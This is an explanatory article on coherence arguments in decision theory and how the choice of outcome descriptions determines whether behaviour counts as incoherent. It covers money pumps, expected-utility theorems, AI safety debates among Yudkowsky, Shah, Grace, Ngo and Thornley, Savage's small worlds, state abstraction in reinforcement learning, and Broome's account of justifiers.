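# Coherence relative to a natural ontology or level of abstraction

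## Coherence, outcomes and the objection that any behaviour passes

In decision theory, an agent is coherent when its choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. It can be coherent even if its ranking reflects bad taste or bad morals. Economists use the idea to model consumers, and philosophers use it as a minimal standard of rationality. Since the late 2000s, AI safety researchers have also used it to predict how very capable machines will behave.

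An agent's preferences rank outcomes, and the analyst chooses how to describe those outcomes. "A mushroom pizza" is one description, and "a mushroom pizza that arrives after the diner has sent back a pepperoni one" is a finer one. If analysts may describe outcomes as finely as they like, almost any behaviour fits some consistent ranking, and we learn very little about an agent by calling it coherent.

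An ontology is the set of variables and categories a model uses to describe the world. Coarse-graining means grouping many detailed states into one cell and ignoring the differences within it. In the standard example from physics, the microstate of a gas gives the position and velocity of every molecule, while a macrostate gives only a summary, such as temperature, that a vast number of microstates share. Describing a dinner by its topping is also coarse-graining, because the cell "mushroom" covers every possible arrangement of the mushrooms.

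### Preferences and the pizza cycle

A preference compares two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begins with two conditions on preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent finds at least one at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that an agent who finds mushroom at least as good as pepperoni, and anchovy at least as good as mushroom, also finds anchovy at least as good as pepperoni. If preferences over a finite set of options meet both conditions, one can number the options so that better ones get higher numbers. Such a numbering is a utility function.

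Many economists work with revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what an agent chooses when other options are available. This reading almost guarantees completeness, because the agent has to pick something. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, which leaves completeness open to doubt. In the encyclopedia's example, someone might reasonably have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty.

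Suppose a diner with a pepperoni pizza will pay a dollar to swap pepperoni for mushroom, a dollar to swap mushroom for anchovy, and a dollar to swap anchovy for pepperoni. After three trades, the diner has a pepperoni pizza again and three dollars less. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each of which the agent prefers to make, that leaves the agent worse off by its own preferences. The diner has followed a dominated strategy, since keeping the first pizza and the cash was also possible and does better in one respect and worse in none. No utility function over toppings fits these choices, because it would have to rank mushroom above pepperoni, anchovy above mushroom, and pepperoni above anchovy, and so give pepperoni a higher number than itself.

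In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on risks from advanced AI, gives a version with onion, pineapple and mushroom in which the diner loses only one penny. He notes that three toppings have at least six consistent orderings and that any of them would prevent the loss. The argument therefore permits any preferences among the toppings, provided they are consistent.

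It rests on two assumptions about outcomes. The diner must want money, which is used here to measure what each swap is worth, and the pepperoni pizza at the end must count as the same outcome as the one at the start.

### Expected utility

Most real choices have uncertain results, and a ranking of certain outcomes does not settle how to choose between gambles. The usual rule is to maximize expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. This rule depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Suppose another diner, with consistent tastes, likes anchovy best and pepperoni least, and is indifferent between getting mushroom for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of anchovy and a 1/4 chance of pepperoni. If pepperoni has utility 0 and anchovy has utility 1, then mushroom has utility 3/4.

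In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit this rule. They start from a finite set of outcomes and consider preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities of those outcomes. Besides completeness and transitivity they assume two more axioms:

- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
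- **Independence.** If B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third option C.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on the outcomes. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales. The theorem places no restriction on what the analyst includes in the set of outcomes.

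### Yudkowsky's claim and Thornley's objection

In AI safety, these ideas go back to Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2007 that self-improving machines would come to maximize expected utility because anything else leaves them open to exploitation. Yudkowsky gives a more careful version of the argument in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. He imagines someone who will pay 50 dollars for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, 50 more to go on to San Jose, and another 50 to return to Berkeley, spending 150 dollars to end up where they started. Yudkowsky argues that any strong and general optimizing process tends to remove such visible waste, whether the process is training, redesign by programmers or the agent's revision of itself. The resulting agent should look coherent to humans, in the sense that they cannot predict any particular violation of coherence in advance.

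Yudkowsky extends the argument to gambles with the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which most people violate independence. They prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. He runs the second pair on two ten-sided dice, where a roll of 90 to 99 wins the smaller prize and a roll of 91 to 99 wins the larger. A switch decides which gamble counts, and it starts on the smaller prize. The player pays a penny to move it to the larger. If the first die then comes up 9, the smaller prize has become certain and the larger has a 90% chance, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back. Whatever the dice show, the player would have saved money by leaving the switch alone.

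"Appear" is an important word in the claim. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence takes more computation than any real agent has. He also allows that some incoherence may be too harmless to be worth fixing and that the argument may not apply to some unusual designs, and he advises against safety plans that depend on coherence. The basic argument is still in use. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and the agent who pays to trade around a cycle as reasons to expect utility maximizers.

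Shorter versions of the argument tend to drop the qualifications. They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent either acts as an expected-utility maximizer or follows a dominated strategy. The philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the cited theorems and found none that shows this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and the later theorems of Leonard Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey show that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but none of them involves dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

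Thornley objects most strongly to completeness. An agent can lack a strict preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap. If it is indifferent, adding a small bonus to either option makes it prefer that option. If it has a preferential gap, a small bonus may not create a preference. For example, someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn when the egg comes with a dollar. Agents with such gaps cannot be expected-utility maximizers because they violate completeness.

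These preferences need not make an agent exploitable. Suppose the agent can take the egg with the dollar, or move on to a choice between the album and the egg alone. It might move on and then pick the egg alone, which is worse than what it passed up. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one already turned down. An agent that foresees the offers and follows this policy avoids the loss without acting against any of its preferences. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, gives a similar case in *Why subagents*. His agent behaves like a committee of two that acts only when both members agree. It keeps whichever topping it has, pepperoni or mushroom, and refuses to trade for the other. No utility function over toppings describes this agent, but no series of trades can drain its money.

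This objection does not apply to the diner who pays three dollars to end up with the topping they started with, because that diner has a definite preference between every pair of toppings. It blocks the further inference from "this agent does not throw money away" to "this agent maximizes expected utility". Under Thornley's policy, the agent's choice depends on what it has previously turned down, so an observer who records only the available options may see it choose differently from the same menu.

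### Shah's construction

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different problem: if outcomes may be anything at all, no behaviour fails the test.

Let h be a history, meaning everything that has happened up to the moment of choice. A policy names an action for every possible history. Pick any policy, however erratic, and define a utility function by this rule:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

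Suppose the agent makes T choices and its total utility is the sum over all of them. An agent that follows the policy scores 1 on every choice, regardless of chance events, so its expected total is T, the highest possible. An agent that departs from the policy even once scores 0 on that choice and finishes with at most T − 1. The policy therefore maximizes expected utility, and since the policy was arbitrary, the same holds for every policy.

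For the diner, the function assigns 1 to paying a dollar to replace the first pepperoni pizza with mushroom, and 1 to each later swap in the cycle. The contradiction disappears because the function no longer ranks toppings alone, but treats pepperoni at the start and pepperoni after three trades as separate outcomes. Splitting one outcome into several by adding detail to its description is called reindividuation, and it is often legitimate. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home is usually not being exploited, because being home after the trip is a different outcome from being home before it.

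The trick does not need long histories. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) includes a proof that any policy in any Markov decision process is optimal for some reward function. A Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning, and consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states. If the policy involves no randomness, the construction makes it the only optimal one. The proof works as long as rewards can depend on the action itself.

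Shah's construction proves that a suitable utility function always exists. So the statement "this agent maximizes expected utility", with no set of outcomes specified, rules out no behaviour. In particular, it does not imply that the agent will gather resources or resist being switched off. Shah was arguing against the step from "highly intelligent, therefore coherent" to "dangerous".

The construction does not prove that the agent has this function anywhere inside it. It also does not supply a utility function over toppings, and the diner has none. The function is useless for prediction because it has one entry for each history and action, and anyone who can fill in the entries already knows the policy. Shah agrees that "all behaviour can be rationalized as expected-utility maximization" misleads when people quote it alone. He claims that coherence arguments need further assumptions, either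 about the world or about which utility functions to allow. One could require utility functions to be over world states, meaning snapshots of the world at a moment, instead of whole histories. Shah replies that this requirement does not come from the theorem, and he doubts it would suffice unless the states were very coarse and recorded only the features humans care about.

### Grace and Wentworth reply

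Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the construction but denies that it removes the pressure towards coherence. She argues partly that behaviours can differ in probability even if a coherent agent could show any of them, so a prediction can be informative without ruling any out.

The rest of her case depends on the agent's internal preferences. She imagines a creature, Alex, that twitches on the ground, and an observer who can write down a utility function for exactly those twitches. If Alex actually has preferences and they conflict, it has reason to resolve the conflict regardless of that utility function, and its behaviour will then change. A more realistic case is an assistant program that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for 7, and then takes a dollar off for using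 the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars for less than the original 5 would have bought. The program may have wanted that exact sequence. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting something it values.

Grace does not claim to know how strong this pressure is, and she notes that humans still show the Allais pattern after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she is the primary author, lists what an agent would need to reform itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to care, take the loss as a reason to change, and have the means to alter its own preferences. She also suggests that agents which become more coherent will usually become more goal-directed, which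 is a plausible guess. She concedes that some creatures face no pressure at all. One that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is consistent, because it treats a red ball on a Tuesday as a different thing from one on another day. Her reply thus lets the agent's own categories determine what counts as a distinct outcome, and it works only where the agent has preferences distinct from its behaviour.

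Wentworth replies that a single run of events is easy to rationalize by declaring it the best possible run. This is harder once we specify the system's full counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in all the situations it did not meet. Engineers can often find this out by rerunning a program with different prices or a different starting pizza, and Wentworth expects coherence theorems to have real content even for a bacterium swimming in search of food. Shah agrees that expected-utility maximization is no longer vacuous when counterfactual behaviour is available. He adds that this means studying a particular system, whereas the argument he attacked was supposed to work for any intelligent system.

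Counterfactual behaviour is probably a useful test of coherence only when the utility function can't refer to histories and actions. A policy already specifies what to do after every possible history, including those that never occur, so a utility function over histories and actions, U(h, a), can fit the counterfactual behaviour as well as the actual behaviour, however much data there is. Counterfactuals become informative when the observer holds an outcome fixed and varies the route to it, for instance by offering the same mushroom pizza at the same price after different earlier trades. A utility function over toppings and money must favour the same choice each time. But this test requires someone to decide first that these pizzas all count as the same outcome.

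Under the proposal to use natural variables, the analyst first defines the outcomes in terms of things like objects, resources and physical macrostates, then asks whether any single utility function over them fits what the agent does. If the outcomes are toppings and money, and more money is better than less, a diner who pays to trade toppings in a circle fails this test, because the diner ends up with the original topping and less money. If the analyst may add the history of trades to the outcomes after seeing the result, the diner passes, and so does everyone else. The proposal therefore needs a reason, independent of the behaviour being tested, for preferring some variables to others.

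## How finer and coarser outcomes change which choices count as incoherent

Let X be a set of detailed outcomes, such as every possible pizza dinner together with the trades that led up to it. Let C be a smaller set of cells, such as the three toppings. A map φ sends each outcome x to its cell φ(x), so every dinner that ends in a mushroom pizza goes to "mushroom", whatever trades led to it. An analyst chooses φ by choosing the variables for a coherence test.

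Suppose some utility function u on the cells fits the agent's choices. Then this function on the detailed outcomes fits them too:

U(x) = u(φ(x))

U assigns each detailed outcome the utility that u assigns to its cell, so it ranks any two outcomes as u ranks their cells. A gamble also has the same expected utility under U as under u, because the probability of a cell is the total probability of the outcomes in it. Choices that are coherent over coarse outcomes therefore stay coherent over finer ones.

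The converse fails, because a utility function on detailed outcomes can give different numbers to two outcomes in the same cell. We can draw each outcome as a dot, with an arrow from every outcome the agent gave up to the one it preferred. Some ranking fits the choices if no path along the arrows returns to its start. Coarse-graining merges dots, which can turn an open path into a loop. Splitting dots can break a loop but can't create one. If the agent pays to move between two outcomes in the same cell, the arrow runs from that cell to itself, and this choice alone makes the agent incoherent over C.

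Choices that are coherent under one description of the outcomes stay coherent under any finer description, but may become incoherent under a coarser one. Often, though, neither description refines the other, and this rule doesn't apply. For example, sorting dinners by topping ignores price, and sorting them by price ignores topping, so an agent's choices may be coherent under either description and incoherent under the other.

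### A trip around San Francisco Bay

AI researcher Richard Ngo examines the effect of these choices in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), using a version of Yudkowsky's taxi passenger. The passenger pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco.

Suppose the outcomes are the cities and the traveller could always have stayed put. Ngo requires each city to have one fixed value, made up of the worth of being there and what the traveller can expect from the best course of action afterwards. Call these values V(F), V(J) and V(B), and let c be the worth of $50. Paying to leave San Francisco makes sense only if V(J) − c is at least V(F). The other two legs require V(B) − c to be at least V(J), and V(F) − c to be at least V(B). Going round the whole cycle therefore requires V(F) − 3c to be at least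 V(F), which is impossible if money is worth anything.

If outcomes include memories of the route, the trip ends in F′, which is San Francisco with memories of San Jose and Berkeley, and the last condition becomes V(F′) − c ≥ V(B). All three conditions hold if the traveller values F′ at least $150 more than F, so the preferences no longer form a cycle. Outcomes can differ in other ways too. Ngo mentions that the traveller may be sunburned or have edited a blog post on the way, and will certainly be a little older.

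Finally, outcomes can be described as "somewhere in the Bay Area" plus an amount of money. A traveller who set out with $1,000 now has $850 and is still in the Bay Area, so the trip wasted $150. As with the pizza cycle, this conclusion assumes that the traveller wants money. This grouping also makes some choices count as incoherent even though they pass the city test. For example, someone who pays $50 to get to San Jose and stays there, perhaps to live near a parent, has wasted $50 under this description.

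Ngo uses the example to test the proposal that outcomes be snapshots of the world instead of whole histories. He shares Shah's doubts about the proposal because no two snapshots are exactly alike, so if outcomes are defined finely enough, no choices count as incoherent. People avoid this problem by ignoring small details. We think someone is inconsistent if they refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, even though they now remember the first offer. But the theorems allow an agent to care enormously about that memory, or about the pattern of static on a television.

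Ngo concludes that saying highly optimized agents appear coherent is meaningful only when outcomes are sorted by the features humans consider important. The standard arguments don't justify that restriction, and he would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and speak instead of "goal-directedness", which is openly subjective. He later added a note saying he was no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence but stood by the broad argument. The point about F′ seems to hold however the definitions change, since it requires only that outcomes include what the traveller remembers.

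Always leaving memory out of the outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. An agent may go from a good place to a bad one and back to learn something, which counts as a pointless loop if the outcomes exclude memory. Some goals also depend on the past. In Ngo's example, an author wants to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. In any given year, there may be no surviving record of whether someone read it in an earlier year, so a snapshot of the world may not be enough to determine whether the author has succeeded. If the laws of physics are reversible, a complete microstate might contain the answer in principle, but a macrostate would not.

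One repair is to add to the outcomes a yes-or-no variable for whether someone has read the book every year so far. This makes the author's choices coherent and adds far less detail than a full history would. But an analyst would think of adding it only after guessing what the author wants.

### How much a test rules out

We can measure how much a set of outcomes excludes by counting patterns of choice. Suppose an agent picks one option from every pair of n options. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and two possible picks from each, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) patterns of strict choice. Only n! of these are transitive, because each transitive pattern corresponds to a ranking of the options from best to worst.

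| Options | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

With three toppings, transitivity rules out only two patterns of pairwise choice, the cycles in each direction. A diner who tosses a coin to choose between each pair would satisfy transitivity three times out of four. With ten toppings, the same diner would almost certainly violate it.

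These numbers are correct only if mushroom is the same outcome whatever the diner could have had instead. Suppose we label each outcome with the menu it came from. "Mushroom when the alternative was pepperoni" and "mushroom when the alternative was anchovy" are then different outcomes, and each appears in exactly one pair. Shah's method of assigning 1 to whatever the agent picks and 0 to everything else then fits every pattern of choices, for any n. The label can also mark a difference the person cares about. For example, someone may think it cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is sightseeing.

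Most disputes concern descriptions between these extremes. Suppose a diner chooses between each pair of three toppings at lunch and again at dinner. These six choices have 64 possible patterns. If the outcomes are toppings alone, the diner must follow the same ranking at both meals to be coherent, so only 6 patterns are coherent. If the outcomes are toppings at a particular meal, the diner may follow any ranking at lunch and any ranking at dinner, so 6 × 6 = 36 patterns are coherent. If the outcomes also include the menu, all 64 are coherent.

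A theory that allows more patterns will usually fit more people, so a good fit is impressive only if the theory could easily have failed. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a simple correction, which Selten (1991), in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*, defends against alternatives:

predictive success = share of subjects who pass − share of possible patterns the theory allows

The score runs from −1 to 1. If every pattern is equally likely, people who choose at random score about zero. In a hypothetical example, 70% of diners pass when the outcomes are toppings, 85% pass when they are toppings at a meal, and everyone passes once the menu is included. The scores are 0.61, 0.29 and 0, so the description that fits everyone has no predictive success.

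Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, apply the measure to revealed-preference tests, which data may pass only because the conditions are very easy to satisfy. They report that using the measure can radically change how well economic theory appears to perform.

The measure penalizes fine outcomes, but it can give a sensible coarse grouping and a silly one the same penalty. For example, an analyst could group mushroom at lunch with pepperoni at dinner, pepperoni at lunch with anchovy at dinner, and anchovy at lunch with mushroom at dinner. This grouping has three cells and allows 6 patterns out of 64, just as grouping by topping does. There are six ways to match the toppings across the two meals, and any diner with a consistent ranking at each meal fits exactly one of them. An analyst who picks the matching after seeing the choices therefore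 accepts 36 patterns while appearing to use a test that allows only 6. Selten's correction works only if the analyst fixes the grouping in advance, and it provides no way to choose the grouping.

### Small worlds

Leonard Savage faced a similar problem in his theory of choice under uncertainty. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) describes a decision in terms of states of the world, which settle everything relevant that the person is unsure about, and acts, which give a consequence in each state. A small world is a coarse version of this description. For someone who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state. It covers 2,048 (2^11) states of the world that contains all twelve eggs, because each of the other eleven may be good or rotten.

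Savage had no objection in principle to using the larger world. At the limit, though, a person would have to choose a policy for their entire life in advance and in full detail. He called that "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could do it, and wanted people to apply his theory to small, isolated decisions. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) criticizes modern followers for treating the theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

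Savage uses the example of Jones to examine how well a small world stands in for a larger one. Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. In the small world, each choice has one certain result. In the larger world, the value of the convertible depends on whether Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, whether someone in the family falls ill and whether prices rise sharply. "Convertible" is then an act with a different consequence in each detailed state, and its value is the probability-weighted average of the values of those consequences.

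Each small-world consequence has one such average, so the consequences are ranked consistently and Savage's grouping can't produce a cycle, although grouping by city can. "Convertible" covers the same spread of possibilities in every choice Jones makes, but what "San Francisco" stands for changes after the trip. Coarse outcomes are much less likely to produce cycles when the hidden details don't change systematically from one choice to the next.

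A person's choices may still violate other coherence requirements. Under one of Savage's postulates, learning a small-world event should not reverse the ranking of two consequences. Suppose Jones prefers the sedan overall but would prefer the convertible in a hot summer. If the small world's states include the weather but its only consequences are "sedan" and "convertible", Jones violates the postulate. Replacing "convertible" with "convertible in a hot summer" and "convertible in a cool summer" removes the violation.

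A small world can also satisfy every postulate and still mislead. Suppose Jones thinks a hot summer has a probability of 1/2, and a free convertible is worth 3 units in a hot summer and 1 in a cool one, so 2 on average. A ticket that wins the convertible if the summer is hot is then worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 units, which is three quarters of the value of getting the convertible for certain. An analyst who treats the convertible as a fixed prize will conclude that Jones thinks a hot summer is 75% likely. In general, if prize h is better than prize g, the apparent probability of an event B is

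Q(B) = P(B) × (average advantage of h over g if B happens) ÷ (average advantage of h over g overall),

where P(B) is the person's actual probability. Savage calls a small world that satisfies the postulates a pseudo-microcosm, and a true microcosm if its probabilities and utilities also match those of the large world. He proved that the utilities always match but the probabilities may not.

Savage thought there was little danger of being fooled in practice. In a lottery, for instance, the numbers drawn have no bearing on what a car is worth to the winner. But he couldn't find a general way to check this without analysing the large world. He also gave no rule for choosing small worlds. He left the choice to "judgment and experience", adding that people agree about it considerably in practice.

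### Which groupings preserve good decisions

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, have more definite results. Realistic problems have too many states to treat separately, so researchers use state abstraction. A map φ sends detailed states to a smaller number of abstract ones, and the program plans as if all the states mapped to the same abstract state were identical. Researchers then ask whether the best policy for the abstract problem is also best for the original.

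In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (2006), Walsh, Li and Littman summarize their earlier answers for five kinds of grouping. An action's value here is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, usually with later rewards discounted. Q-learning is a standard method for estimating these values from experience.

| What states in the same cell share | Is the best plan over cells best in the full problem? | Q-learning over the cells |
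|---|---|---|
| Immediate rewards and chances of moving to each cell | Yes | Finds a best policy |
| Value of every action under every policy | Yes | Finds a best policy |
| Value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes | Finds a best policy |
| Best action and its value | Yes | Estimates may never settle, but their top-rated actions are best |
| Best action only | Not always | Can settle on a worse policy |

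Grouping states by best action can fail when an agent is deciding which state to head for, even though the agent should do the same thing throughout each cell. Suppose the best action in each of two rooms is to open a box, but one box holds $10 and the other $1. Grouping by best action puts both rooms in one cell, so a planner in the corridor sees no difference between them and enters whichever costs less. An analyst who uses the same cells to judge a well-informed agent will wrongly conclude that it wasted $2 if it pays that much extra to enter the $10 room. Grouping by both the best action and its value puts the rooms in separate cells.

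Walsh and colleagues use a small grid world to show how much each condition discards. Each state has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. The colour affects only the cost of changing the colour, which is never worth doing. Preserving the value of every action requires the colour and both positions. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the positions. Preserving just the best action requires only the horizontal position, but planning with that position alone gives a worse policy.

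These exact criteria for a good grouping all refer to rewards or values, so checking whether a grouping is safe requires knowing the agent's goals. An engineer who wrote the reward function can do this check, but an analyst trying to find out what an unfamiliar agent wants cannot. This limits the criteria's use in the proposal to use natural variables, even though they seem to be what it needs.

The exact conditions are also very strict. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstraction can't group anything when no two situations are identical, which is the same difficulty as with F and F′. They instead group nearly identical situations and show that behaviour can stay close to optimal. The natural counterpart for a coherence test is to tolerate small payments to move within a cell and treat only larger ones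 as evidence of waste.

### Agents that see more than the analyst

An optimal agent can look inconsistent to an analyst who sees only the cells, because it acts differently in states that the analyst can't tell apart. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) describe a student who meets an adviser three times a week and each time offers a choice of two places. The student suspects a cycle because, out of 30 offers for each pair, the adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times.

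In fact the adviser always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. She teaches beside the alumni centre on Mondays, beside the library on Wednesdays and across from the coffee shop on Fridays. On each day she ranks the places by distance, so her ranking is transitive. The cycle appears only because the student has merged her choices from the three days.

This could become an excuse for anything, since one can always suppose that the agent saw something the analyst missed. Regenwetter and colleagues show that the excuse has limits. Suppose an agent's ranking varies from day to day but is transitive each day. If it picks A over B on 90% of occasions and B over C on 90%, then both preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, the agent also prefers A to C. In general,

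P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The adviser satisfies this, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Suppose a second adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C only 70%. This adviser violates the condition, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than the limit of 1. Distance can't explain the second adviser's choices, wherever that adviser teaches. When Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered data from more than 20 studies of people and animals, including some designed to produce intransitive choices, they found violations only about as often as chance would produce them.

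The inequality assumes that the probabilities of the unseen circumstances don't depend on which pair is on offer. If the building where the adviser taught depended on which two places the student was about to suggest, any percentages would be possible. Letting the unseen circumstances depend on the menu has the same effect as including the menu in the outcomes.

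## Requiring a reason to treat two outcomes as different

An analyst who is allowed to label each outcome with the menu it came from can make any choices look coherent. But sometimes the menu does change what a person gets. Philosophers have therefore looked for a rule that lets us treat two outcomes as different only when we have a reason to. They mostly discuss transitivity, because it is the simplest coherence condition and among the hardest to give up.

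### Maurice and the polite guest

John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) discusses a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains for home. Turning them down for Rome doesn't trouble him, since that seems cultured. His preferences form a cycle, although he has an understandable reason for each of them.

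The usual repair is to split "home" in two. Let H₁ be staying at home without being a coward, and H₂ be staying at home and being one. Maurice likes H₁ best and H₂ least. If A ≻ B means that he prefers A to B, his ranking is

H₁ ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ H₂.

The same trick removes any cycle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can replace A with "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C":

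A (not B) ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A (not C).

A longer cycle also needs only one split, because cutting a loop at one point opens it. Splitting works whatever A, B and C are, and whether or not the person has a reason for the cycle.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) argues that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells one of his examples. A host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will keep the one the guest leaves. The guest takes a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the large one. These choices form a cycle, but it disappears if "a large apple that leaves the host with a small one" counts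 as a separate outcome, which the guest ranks last.

In Sen's own version, the guest takes nothing when one apple remains in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) deal with this case without splitting any outcomes, by listing the choices that a norm forbids, such as taking the last apple. A person's choices count as coherent if some ranking places each chosen option at least as high as every other option the norm allowed. When one apple remains, the norm allows only taking nothing, so we can't infer that the guest dislikes apples. But Bossert and Suzumura require only that a norm leave at least one option open on every menu. An analyst could therefore invent a norm that forbids everything the person didn't choose, and all behaviour would again count as coherent. To avoid this, the method needs independent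 evidence of the norm.

### Broome's two remedies

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, uses an investor called Herb to show why splitting outcomes needs a limit. Herb's only objective is a higher return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when he could have Renault, but he likes buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault. If we split "Fiat" by its alternative, Fiat over Renault goes to the top of his ranking, Fiat over Volkswagen goes to the bottom, and the cycle is gone. Herb's preferences have the same structure as Maurice's, so anyone who accepts Maurice's and rejects Herb's must be relying on the reasons behind them.

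Broome calls a difference between two outcomes a justifier if it makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He proposes two ways of using justifiers to limit splitting:

- **The principle of individuation.** Two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ by a justifier.
- **The rational requirement of indifference.** An analyst may distinguish outcomes that don't differ by a justifier, but a rational agent must be indifferent between them.

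For Broome, a justifier must make an outcome better or worse. If it really is cowardly to refuse the mountains and stay at home, H₂ is worse than H₁ and Maurice may rank them differently. Fiat shares presumably become no better or worse when the alternative changes from Volkswagen to Renault. Herb therefore has only one Fiat outcome under the principle, and his preferences form a cycle. Under the requirement he has two, but he violates the requirement by preferring one to the other.

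Broome treats the two remedies as essentially the same condition. Let φ(x) be the cell containing outcome x, where two outcomes share a cell when they don't differ by a justifier. The principle makes these cells the outcomes. The requirement keeps the detailed outcomes but allows only utility functions that give every outcome in a cell the same utility. These functions all have the form U(x) = u(φ(x)), where u assigns utilities to cells, so both remedies allow the same choices.

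Broome argues against a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume, who thought someone could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without being unreasonable. On this view, no single preference is irrational. A moderate Humean adds that a person's preferences must be consistent.

Broome argues that a moderate Humean can accept neither remedy. The requirement rules out a particular preference, since it forbids Herb to prefer one Fiat outcome to the other. The principle has the same problem, because nobody can apply it without first deciding which preferences are rational. But without either remedy, Herb and everyone else may split outcomes as they like, and transitivity then places no limit on anyone's practical preferences. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean must either allow any pattern of choice or stop being a Humean. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality,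 Preferences, and Utility Theory*, likewise holds that blocking the recipe requires a substantive theory of rationality.

It is hard to say which differences are justifiers. Filipović imagines that Maurice doesn't worry about cowardice, but knows that at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly after turning down the real thing. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of certain pairings isn't one too, since both are bad feelings that a particular alternative causes. If it isn't a justifier, Maurice can fairly ask why he should ignore a feeling he will have. Broome's theory would need a list of feelings that count as justifiers. Without one, it gives plausible answers in clear cases, but in unclear ones we have to decide whether the preference is rational before we can say whether there is a justifier.

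### Relying on what the agent cares about

James Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, is sympathetic to Hume's view and looks for a test that doesn't condemn any single preference. He asks about preferences between options that nobody could offer together. Maurice can't choose between H₁ and mountaineering, because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is available, but he can imagine the comparison. Since he prefers H₁ to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, transitivity requires him to prefer H₁ to mountaineering. Dreier counts him as rational if he does, but counts his preferences as irrational if he hadn't noticed the cycle or doesn't care how staying at home compares with mountaineering.

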